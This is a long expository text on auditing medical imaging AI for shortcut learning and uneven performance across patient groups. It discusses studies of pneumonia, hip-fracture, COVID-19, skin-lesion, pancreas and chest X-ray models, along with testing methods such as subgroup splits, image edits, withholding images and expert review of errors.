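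More comparisons also mean more false alarms. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.25%. The stricter threshold makes real gaps in small groups harder to detect, so it is often better to treat a suspicious gap as a lead and test it on new cases.

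Automated tools have the same problem. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combined many methods that look for traces of attributes such as sex or race in a model's internal representation of an image. Three of the methods reported a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none. Requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree removed the false alarms, but a weak shortcut triggered only five, so this rule would have missed it.

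*Confounding* is harder to deal with than chance. In the table, the model does equally well on men and women X-rayed with the same machine. It does worse on women overall only because more of them were X-rayed with the portable one. A tester can discover this by comparing men and women within each machine, by choosing men and women who match on the other columns, or by fitting a regression that includes all the columns. All three methods can adjust only for facts on record. Adjusting doesn't remove the harm, because the model still misses 20% of the women and 15% of the men, but the developer now knows to work on portable X-rays.

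### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a classifier on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from both hospitals combined. When the researchers split the results by hospital, the AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

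The pooled AUC can be higher than the AUC at either hospital because AUC compares pairs of films, one with pneumonia and one without, and pooling adds pairs with one film from each hospital. The labels showed pneumonia on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films and 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 91% of the films with pneumonia, while NIH supplied about 80% of the films without it. In most pairs, a model could pick the film with pneumonia by knowing only which hospital each came from. Zech and colleagues checked this by ranking the films by hospital alone and got an AUC of 0.861.

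Another classifier identified which of the two hospitals a film came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the films from each. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH film were enough on their own to identify its source.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the inflated score, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals' patients and 0.732 on patients from a third source, in Indiana. When the researchers set the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' patients and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is clear evidence that the model used the hospital as a shortcut. The fall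 is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia and the 95% interval was 0.552 to 0.730.

Part of the difference in pneumonia rates came from the proxy labels. The software for Mount Sinai's reports labelled an X-ray positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. A model that recognised the hospital could therefore also predict how readily its X-rays would be labelled positive.

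Splitting by hospital can also be too coarse. Within Mount Sinai, a classifier distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only after looking at the images.

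### Hip fractures and the circumstances of care

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019), by some of the same researchers, studied how much a model could learn from the circumstances of a patient's care. It used about 23,600 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals, 3% of which showed a fracture. The image model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same images, the researchers could also identify the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and predict whether a doctor had marked the request as a priority (0.79). Facts about care such as these predicted fracture better without any image, with an AUC of 0.89.

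The researchers then tested the image model on sets that were about half fractures. They kept the same 207 X-rays with fractures each time, but chose the X-rays without fractures to resemble them in more and more respects:

| How they chose the X-rays without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
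| Also matched on scanner, department and other facts about care | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model did no better than guessing. Most of its apparent skill had come from recognising what kind of patient was in the image and how the hospital had treated them, which an audit by age and sex alone would not have revealed.

This fairly weak model had only 572 X-rays with fractures to learn from, and the researchers shrank every image to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have blurred the fracture lines. When they ran the same test on the stronger hip-fracture model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues later examined, it kept an AUC of 0.99 after matching, although they had fewer columns to match on. That model first zoomed in on the hip joint, which removed most of the image where a scanner's marks might appear, and it examined the joint at higher resolution. Hip X-rays evidently contain enough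 information to detect fractures without these shortcuts.

Later accounts have overstated the role of the scanner. Cajas and colleagues write that scanner identity predicted fracture "with perfect accuracy", but the perfect score was for identifying the scanner from the image.

### Missed disease by age, sex, race and insurance

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained classifiers on three public chest X-ray datasets and on all three combined (707,626 images). They measured how often a model labelled patients as having no finding when the existing labels showed at least one. In MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, this error was more common for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The error was also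 most common for women and younger patients in CheXpert, another of the three datasets, and in the combined data.

In ChestX-ray14, however, the model missed disease most often in men and in patients over 80. The rate for the over-80s was calculated from only 37 test samples. The dataset also comes from a research hospital that admits patients because they have a disease under study, so its patients may differ from those of an ordinary hospital.

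The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was wrongly labelling these patients healthy, since a model that was just less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds. But using the same cut-off for every group can produce the same pattern when disease is rarer in one of them. If few young patients in the training data are ill, the model learns to give young patients lower scores, so it misses more of the ill ones and raises fewer false alarms about the healthy ones. A lower cut-off for young patients would find more disease but also cause more false alarms.

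The choice of error rate can even reverse the ranking of groups. Suppose 30% of older patients and 5% of younger ones are ill. The model misses 10% of the ill older patients and 20% of the ill younger ones, and clears 80% of the healthy patients in each group. Ill younger patients are then twice as likely to be missed as ill older ones, and this is the measure that matters for patients who are ill. Yet only 1.3% of the younger patients the model clears are ill, compared with 5.1% of the older ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar reversal in their own data, where this second measure favoured women and younger patients.

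The labels may also be wrong. If doctors overlook more disease in Black patients, their reports omit it too, and the true gap could be larger than the measured one. The labelling software might also be less accurate for some groups. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (2022) raised dataset bias as a problem for such findings. Splitting the results showed that error rates differed between groups, but not how much of the difference was due to the model.

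Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a newer type of model, CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with their written reports instead of from diagnosis labels. It too missed disease more often in women, younger adults and Black patients. On 666 CheXpert images with expert labels, its accuracy was similar to or higher than that of three radiologists on three findings, but its gaps between groups were larger. This comparison is stronger evidence than a gap measured against report labels, because the model and the radiologists were judged on the same cases against the same reference standard.

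Some other gaps that Yang and colleagues report are less reliable. In a Spanish dataset, the gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 was more than 20 points for 45 of 48 findings. It was 100 points for tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes inserted through the neck), but only 163 images across all ages showed one, so this figure is probably based on very few young patients.

### Models that can read a patient's race

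Developers cannot prevent these gaps just by withholding a patient's race from the model, because a model can infer race from medical images. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and the models also worked on images from other hospitals.

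Gichoya and colleagues checked whether the patient data they had could indirectly explain how the models predicted race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, diagnosis labels with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together with about 0.65. The models could still predict race when the training images came from a single type of equipment or one hospital location. They could also do so when the researchers removed bone density information or filtered the images until no anatomy was visible. The models usually did nearly as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole image. The researchers could not identify the feature responsible.

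Radiologists had long assumed that they could not see race in an X-ray, and Yang and colleagues later tested this. Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging guessed patients' race from 480 X-rays and did only slightly better than chance. A simple classifier using CheXzero's internal representation identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. Expert labels could not have revealed this ability, since the experts don't share it. Researchers found it because hospitals had recorded the race patients reported.

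The result does not hold equally well for every type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could accurately predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, including at other institutions. Race predictions were less accurate and did not carry over well between institutions, and the researchers concluded that the models were relying on known confounders. Even where a model can read race from an image, it may not use it to diagnose disease. To find out whether patients are worse off, testers still have to compare error rates between racial groups, which requires a record of race.

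### The hospital's signature on a pathology slide

A pathology slide's appearance also depends on where it was made. Laboratories cut tissue into thin sections, stain them, usually with a purple and a pink dye, and scan them. Section thickness, dye strength and scanner colours vary between laboratories, so slides from one hospital tend to look alike for reasons unrelated to the tumour. Public collections pool slides from many hospitals, so a model can learn to recognise which hospital submitted each slide. Cajas and colleagues list slide origin among the shortcuts that earlier research found in pathology models.

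*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (Bani, 2026), a review of AI in cancer pathology, reports that accuracy often drops substantially when models are applied to data from new laboratories, scanners, staining methods or patients. It also reports that only a minority of the pathology AI products on sale have peer-reviewed tests on outside data.

The risk is greatest for models that predict a tumour's genetics from an ordinary stained slide. The reference standard is a laboratory test, and pathologists often can't see the relevant pattern, so they can't easily tell whether a model's prediction depends on the tumour or on the staining. In bowel cancer, these models commonly predict *microsatellite instability* (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair that helps doctors choose treatment.

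Suppose two hospitals each contribute 500 bowel tumours to a collection. One is a referral centre where 25% of tumours have MSI; at the other, 5% do. A model that recognises only the hospital, and gives every slide from the referral centre a higher score, has an AUC of 0.70 on the pooled slides but 0.5 within either hospital. Splitting results by submitting hospital is therefore as useful for slides as it was for Zech and colleagues' X-rays.

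Developers can prevent this shortcut from inflating test results by putting all of a hospital's slides in either the training set or the test set. Bani calls for splits by patient and by hospital, and for tests at new hospitals and, where possible, on later slides from the same hospitals. Laboratories should also keep a small set of their own slides that covers the usual variation in staining, thickness, scanners and flaws, and run the model on it before first use and after major changes. Software can make slide colours more uniform, but that alone would not remove differences in thickness or image sharpness.

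Other features of a tumour can also confound predictions of its genetics. In bowel cancer, for example, mutations in the *BRAF* gene are more common in tumours with MSI. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 tumours have MSI and that 60 of these have a *BRAF* mutation, compared with 51 of the other 850. A model that only detects MSI would predict the mutation with an AUC of 0.72, but it couldn't tell mutated from unmutated tumours among those with MSI or among those without it. Testers can discover this by splitting the results by MSI status, which is on record if the laboratory tested for both MSI and the mutation.

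A test at a new hospital would not reveal this second problem, because *BRAF* mutations and MSI occur together there too. Strong performance there would still be good evidence against a hospital shortcut. According to Bani, studies at several sites have consistently found that models predict MSI well enough to help decide which tumours to test first, but Bani still recommends a laboratory test to confirm the result.

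### When the column is missing

Many datasets lack the columns that these checks need. Of the five chest X-ray datasets that Yang and colleagues used, three don't record race. MIMIC-CXR has race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues lacked this information for about 100,000 images. The patients they could compare were therefore sicker than average, and the gaps may be different for other patients.

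One response is to infer the missing facts from the image. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) propose CAPRA in *Beyond Metadata*. For each attribute, such as age band or image quality, a model estimates the probability that an image belongs to each group. CAPRA then compares these estimates with the recorded facts for a small set of patients and corrects them where they tend to be wrong or overconfident. Testers can use the corrected estimates to split results for patients without metadata. On retinal photographs, most of the benefit came once 2% to 5% of the metadata were available.

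The inferred groups mostly agreed with the recorded ones, but they gave very different pictures of how unevenly a diagnostic model performed:

| Dataset | Agreement with recorded groups | Gap between recorded groups | Gap between inferred groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 83.3% | 4.9 points | 19.0 points |
| Skin lesions | 81.7% | 33.4 points | 10.8 points |
| Chest X-rays | 70.5% | 6.3 points | 22.5 points |

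An auditor wants the true gap, but CAPRA made it look about four times too large on the retinal photographs and three times too small on the skin lesions. Li and colleagues instead treat a smaller gap as better, and point out that CAPRA's gaps on the retinal photographs and X-rays were smaller than those from rival methods. Random mistakes would shrink a gap: if one patient in six ended up in the wrong one of two equal groups, a gap of 20 points would look like 13. Since the gap on the retinal photographs grew, the misplaced images were probably also unusually easy or hard for the diagnostic model. For now, CAPRA is better suited to suggesting where to collect real metadata than to measuring the size of a gap.

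### Groups that nobody recorded

CAPRA can infer only attributes that someone has listed, and a hospital can split its results only by what its columns record. The hip-fracture model kept its AUC of 0.99 in every matched comparison but was still weaker on subtle fractures, which no column recorded.

A mammography study had more recorded facts to split its results by. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a model on 13,390 small regions cut from mammograms. Radiologists had marked some of these as suspicious during routine screening and recorded what they saw. The model recognised 93% of the suspicious regions overall, but only 81% of those with *architectural distortion*, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. After adjustment for race, age, breast density and other findings, the odds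 of a miss were about 2.6 times as high for regions with distortion. The misses were not necessarily cancers, because doctors had never biopsied 88% of the test regions with distortion, and only 3% were known to be cancer.

Race and age explained much less. Nearly every difference in misses by race or age looked highly significant before adjustment, and almost none did afterwards. Confounding may account for only part of this change, because the unadjusted tests treated each of 200 resamplings of the same images as new data. That makes trivial differences look certain, so the regression is the better guide here. For example, the model recognised 93.1% of suspicious regions in Black patients and 91.8% in White patients, and the unadjusted test gave p < 0.001 even though each figure had a margin of error of more than a point. The same test found no significant difference for architectural distortion,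 where the gap was about 12 points.

Woo and colleagues found the model's weakness on distortion without paying for new labels because radiologists had already recorded the finding in a structured form. In effect, the hospitals had already paid for these expert labels during ordinary care. If the dataset had included only age and race, the model would have looked about equally good for everyone.

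Grouping images by appearance requires no recorded facts. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (2026), Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues used software to sort skin-lesion images into seven clusters. One cluster contained no malignant lesions. Across the other six, a standard model's AUC for telling malignant from benign lesions ranged from 0.61 to 0.82. The clusters matched the patients' recorded age and sex only weakly, so splitting the results by age and sex would have mixed clusters where the model did well with clusters where it did poorly. The paper gives no margins of error for individual clusters, and some of the spread may be chance. The software doesn't describe the clusters, so someone has to look at the images to work out what those in each cluster have in common.

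## Change the image and watch the answer

Comparing groups can show where a model does worse, but not which part of the image is responsible. To find that out, testers can change one feature of an image and run the model again. If they paste a hospital's marker into the corner of a chest X-ray, the lungs look the same, so the model's answer should not change. The test needs no new diagnosis because it compares the model's answers before and after the edit.

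This test needs a control, because any odd-looking change to an image can alter a model's answer. Suppose testers paste the marker onto 200 X-rays and 60 answers change. If a plain grey patch of the same size changes 50 answers, the model is mostly reacting to something being pasted over the image. If the grey patch changes only four, the model relies on the marker.

Testers have changed images in several ways, and each has a different pitfall:

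| Change | What a sound model should do | What else could explain a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove a marker | Give the same answer | The edit covers something useful or looks unfamiliar |
| Mask or cut out the diseased area | Lose most of its accuracy | Signs of the disease remain elsewhere in the image |
| Add a disease with an image generator | Raise its score for that disease only | The generator changed other things too |
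| Withhold the image | Do no better than guessing | The wording of the questions gives the answers away |

### COVID-19 models that relied on markers and posture

Early in the pandemic, researchers reported that AI models could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models in the same way to find out what such models learn. Their 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from an online collection of images taken from scientific papers and other web sources. The X-rays without COVID-19 came from ChestX-ray14, a dataset from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the markers on the images, therefore predicted the label perfectly.

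To test the models at new hospitals, the researchers built a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, and the models lost half of their predictive performance on it. Models trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset than on their own held-out images. This surprised the researchers, because the Spanish X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. However, the X-rays without COVID-19 came from one hospital and the X-rays with it came from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

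The drop could have occurred because the Spanish cases were harder to detect. X-rays in scientific papers probably show unusually clear signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish patients were labeled by laboratory tests, so some of their X-rays might look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The drop remained, and simpler models did no better.

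The researchers then made *heatmaps*, which colour each part of an image by how strongly it influences the model's score. Some highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the markers for left and right, arrows drawn on the image, the image edges or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained an image generator to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble those with it, and vice versa. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

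To confirm that the markers mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the score of the patient with COVID-19 as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the other patient's score more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 X-rays, also raised the score. These figures come from single examples, so they show that the models used these features but not how much the features mattered on average.

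Testing at new hospitals would not have revealed all of this, because some shortcuts work at both the old and the new hospital. If men made up 65% of patients with COVID-19 and 45% of patients without it at two hospitals, a model that recognised only sex would have an AUC of 0.60 at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could identify sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both their own and outside images, and that the difference in posture appeared in both datasets. They concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. The exact share is uncertain because they could not measure how much of the score at new hospitals came from these shared shortcuts.

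### When the shortcut covers the whole image

X-rays from different hospitals still differ after the markers are erased, because X-ray machines, their settings and their software also affect an image's contrast and sharpness. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, tested whether these properties alone could reveal a COVID-19 label. They randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves, altered the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained a "detective" model to tell the halves apart. Since none of the X-rays showed disease, the detective could learn only the alteration.

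Before using the detectives, the researchers checked them on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where patients with and without the disease came from the same hospitals over the same months. The detectives' AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to guessing, as they should be. When the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one group, the detectives separated the groups perfectly.

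On COVIDx, a public dataset for training COVID-19 models, the detectives distinguished patients with COVID-19 from those without it with an AUC of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast. On three other COVID-19 datasets, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. A model trained on the Henry Ford data had an AUC of 0.78 on Henry Ford test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on other datasets.

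COVIDx could contain other shortcuts, so contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole drop. Still, the detectives exposed a serious fault in the dataset without any expert labels, and developers can run them before training a diagnostic model. But each detective finds only the property its makers chose to alter.

### Ink, rulers and coloured patches on skin images

Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues tested a skin-cancer model on images with and without these markings. According to *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* (Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021), the model gave a significantly higher probability of cancer when the ink was present.

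Coloured patches can have the opposite effect. In a version of the public ISIC collection, 46% of 19,298 benign images contained a coloured calibration patch, and none of the 2,506 malignant images did. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) trained a standard classifier on these images. They then pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, leaving out those where the patch covered part of the lesion. The classifier's sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%.

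Nauta and colleagues also used software to replace the patches in benign images with realistic skin. Specificity on those images fell from 99.9% to 78.8%. The classifier could therefore recognise most of these benign lesions without the patch, but a patch next to a cancer usually outweighed the signs of cancer. To check that the pasted patches had not just covered something important, they filled the same areas of the malignant images with artificial skin, and the large drops disappeared.

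They then trained a new classifier on images without patches. Removing patches from benign test images made almost no difference to this classifier, but pasting them into malignant ones still cut sensitivity from 83.9% to 51.2%. It could not have learned to associate patches with benign lesions, so it was probably reacting to an unfamiliar object. A changed answer alone therefore does not prove that a classifier uses a shortcut. The evidence that the original classifier used one is stronger because removing patches also changed its answers.

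The researchers discovered the role of rulers by accident while checking the software that painted skin over parts of an image. In a few of the images where the cancer score dropped most, the software had erased ruler markings, which are more common next to malignant lesions in this collection. There were too few of these images to measure the effect, but they show that random edits can reveal a feature nobody was looking for.

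### A pancreas model that worked without the pancreas

Mahmood and colleagues applied a more drastic edit to CT scans. They trained a model to detect pancreatic cancer on 82 normal scans from one public dataset and 82 scans with tumours from another. They then trained three more models on altered versions of the same scans:

| What the model saw in training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Only the pancreas | 0.82 |
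| The whole scan | 0.95 |
| The scan with the pancreas and any tumour removed | 0.97 |
| Only image noise | 0.98 |

A model that relied on the tumour should have done best with the pancreas alone and no better than guessing without it. The result with the pancreas removed is not conclusive, because the hole still has the shape of the organ and a cancer can affect the tissue around it. The noise images rule out both explanations, since hardly any anatomy could have remained in them. The researchers made them by subtracting neighbouring slices of the scan from each other, discarding any patches with visible structure and averaging the rest.

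The shortcut probably came from differences between scanners. The normal scans were made on Philips and Siemens machines, and the scans with tumours were made on General Electric machines. Mahmood and colleagues could not identify the exact cause because public records left out many of the scanner settings.

Cutting the pancreas out of a scan requires an outline of it, which is a form of expert label, although these scans already had outlines. The noise test doesn't need outlines. The test set had only 17 scans, so small differences between the AUCs mean little, but an AUC of 0.98 on noise is far too high to be chance.

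### Adding a disease to a healthy chest

Image generators allow finer edits. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) combines two existing tools to add a finding to a real X-ray from a written prompt such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs). The researchers took X-rays with no findings and added one to each. Every diagnostic model they tested raised its scores for findings they had not added.

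ElixrB was among the most affected models, and its scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 points. The models seem to have partly learned to recognise sick patients in general, perhaps because many findings occur together in the training data.

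This test needed more expert work than the others because someone had to check that the edits had worked. A radiologist and a radiology resident each assessed 400 edited X-rays and judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight findings, they saw the requested finding in 89% to 99% of cases. Emphysema appeared in only 76% of cases and lung nodules in only 70%, so the researchers dropped both.

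The readers also found changes that nobody had requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the X-rays with added pulmonary oedema, and in 35% to 50% of those with each of the other added findings, so a model that raised its score for an enlarged heart was often right. The enlarged hearts cannot easily explain why adding oedema also raised the scores for hernia, so some of the evidence for shortcuts remains.

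A generator may also leave traces that no reader can see. Zhang and colleagues' contrast detective almost perfectly separated real X-rays from artificial ones made by RoentGen, the generator inside RoentMod. But RoentMod edits a real image instead of creating one from nothing, and Cooke and colleagues found no major change in the overall distribution of brightness. It would still be useful to pass a healthy X-ray through the generator without adding disease, as a control.

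Cooke and colleagues then trained a model on both real and edited X-rays. On outside data, its AUC was 1% to 11% higher for five of six findings than that of a similar model trained only on real X-rays, which supports the view that the shortcuts had been harmful. But each edit had added only one finding, and the new model tended to underestimate a finding when another was present, so the training had partly created the reverse shortcut.

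### Withholding the image

A simpler test for models that answer questions in words is to ask about an X-ray without supplying it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models this way, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six sets of questions about images or videos. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical questions were among the easiest to answer. The models often described the missing image in confident detail. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose images that did not exist, it reported disease, including heart attacks and melanomas, more often than a normal result.

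The 70% to 80% figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would still keep 71% of its accuracy. In another, more convincing experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, which cannot process images, on the text of a large set of chest X-ray questions. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading image model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on those questions is therefore not evidence that a model can interpret an X-ray.

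GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. Testers who announce that the image is missing may therefore underestimate how much a model can get from the text.

A model's accuracy after the image is replaced can also reveal little about how it uses a real X-ray. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. When three of the models answered questions about whether a finding was present, they always said "no". Gemma-4 often declined, replying "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Accuracy on the answered questions therefore depended on how many had "no" as the right answer.

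Their main test was to replace each X-ray with another patient's. If the new patient differs on the finding in question, a correct answer should change. If the new patient is the same in that respect, it should not. The table gives the share of each model's correct answers that changed:

| Model | New patient differs on the finding | New patient is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
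| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed. The other three models used the image, but when a changed image made their correct answers wrong, they kept about half of those answers. On the full set of 2,548 questions, a version of MedGemma that received only text scored 55.3%, better than LLaVA-Med and Mistral.

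The swap needs only a dataset's existing labels. It tests whether a model uses the image, but not whether it uses the right part. X-rays that show a collapsed lung often show a chest drain too, so a model that looked only for drains could still do well.

To test whether models relied on the right part of the image, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. Between 17.5% and 33.5% of the correct answers from the three image-using models changed. When two radiologists read 100 of the same masked X-rays, only 38% and 13% of their correct answers changed. They could often infer the finding from the rest of the image, so a model that keeps its answer has not necessarily used a shortcut. The test is also only as reliable as the expert labels used to choose what to mask, and one of the radiologists judged that only 50 of the 100 marked areas covered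 the main site of the finding.

### Can heatmaps find a shortcut nobody suspects?

Most of these tests start with a suspicion about what influences the model's answer. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, knew that their images came from different sources, and earlier work on pneumonia had shown that models can recognise a hospital by its markers. Heatmaps seem to remove the need for a prior suspicion, because they highlight whatever influences the answer. DeGrave and colleagues argued that explanation methods like these should be required before a model is used on patients.

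In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that idea with shortcuts they had planted. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children before puberty and trained a model to estimate bone age. To confirm that the model had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to X-rays it had placed in other groups, and it moved more than 85% of them into the pre-puberty group. They then compared the model's heatmaps with those of a sound model.

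When the tag was in the image, the faulty model's heatmaps highlighted it. They scored 0.65 to 0.81 against a map showing only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the sound model's heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61 even though it did not use the tag, so an auditor could easily conclude that it did. In images without the tag, the two models' heatmaps differed, but not in ways that pointed to a tag. When the planted shortcut was a blurred background, the heatmaps did not reveal it even to testers who knew about it.

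Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who had not been warned about shortcuts gave a faulty classifier a median rating of 4 without any explanation and 3 with heatmaps or either of two other explanation methods. The explanations made them a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned, the median fell to 2 for only one method, which measures how much a user-chosen concept affects the answer. Radiologists might do better with X-rays than these participants did with dogs, but they would still face the false alarms.

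Some later work is more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare different types of explanation on this task. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes OSCAR, which combines heatmaps from a whole dataset so that nobody has to interpret them one by one.

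To check whether a model uses patients' sex as a shortcut, for example, OSCAR compares it with one model trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data and another trained to identify sex. It divides the heatmaps into regions and ranks the regions by their importance to each model. If the model under test gives more weight than the balanced model to the regions that reveal sex, it is probably using sex as a shortcut.

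Achara and colleagues tried this on CheXpert images in which nearly all patients with fluid around the lungs were women and nearly all the others were men. The correlation between the extra weight and the regions that reveal sex was 0.76 to 0.92 and fell towards zero as they balanced the training data. The balanced model's internal representation still revealed sex almost as clearly (AUC 0.91 versus 0.92), which supports the earlier point that a model can encode an attribute without relying on it for diagnosis.

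OSCAR can locate a shortcut that people cannot see in the image, which is an advance over inspecting heatmaps by eye. But someone must first suspect that the model uses sex as a shortcut, have each patient's sex on record, and have enough data to train a balanced model. OSCAR could not have found the coloured patches unless someone had already labelled the images that contained them.

Two methods in these studies can reveal features that nobody has named. Nauta and colleagues found the rulers by erasing random areas of the images and looking at which erasures changed the model's answer most. DeGrave and colleagues used an image generator that altered whatever distinguished X-rays with COVID-19 from those without it, including the markers and the borders. Both methods produce a small number of images for a person to examine, but neither separates shortcuts from signs of disease. The generator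 changed the lungs as well as the markers, and a person needs medical knowledge to recognise that only the lungs are evidence of COVID-19.

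## Have experts read the errors

A radiologist discovered the chest-drain failure by reading a model's errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model that another researcher had trained on ChestX-ray14, and the radiologist read test X-rays on which the model's answer disagreed with the label. Many of the collapsed lungs the model missed were in patients without a drain. ChestX-ray14 doesn't record drains, so splitting the results by metadata could not have revealed this. Editing the images would have revealed it only if someone had already thought of drains.

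### From a suspicion to a measurement

A pattern among the errors may not explain them, because the correct answers may show the same pattern. If a third of the missed patients are over 70, that means little until someone checks how many of the other patients are over 70. The radiologist therefore marked every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not, and 80% had one. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one.

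The positive predictive value was 0.90 for patients with drains and 0.60 for those without, but this comparison probably exaggerates the problem. There were four times as many patients with drains, and positive predictive value falls when a condition is rarer. If the same false alarms counted against both groups, the value would still have dropped from 0.90 to about 0.69 for a model equally sensitive in both. AUC does not depend on how common the condition is, so it is the better evidence here.

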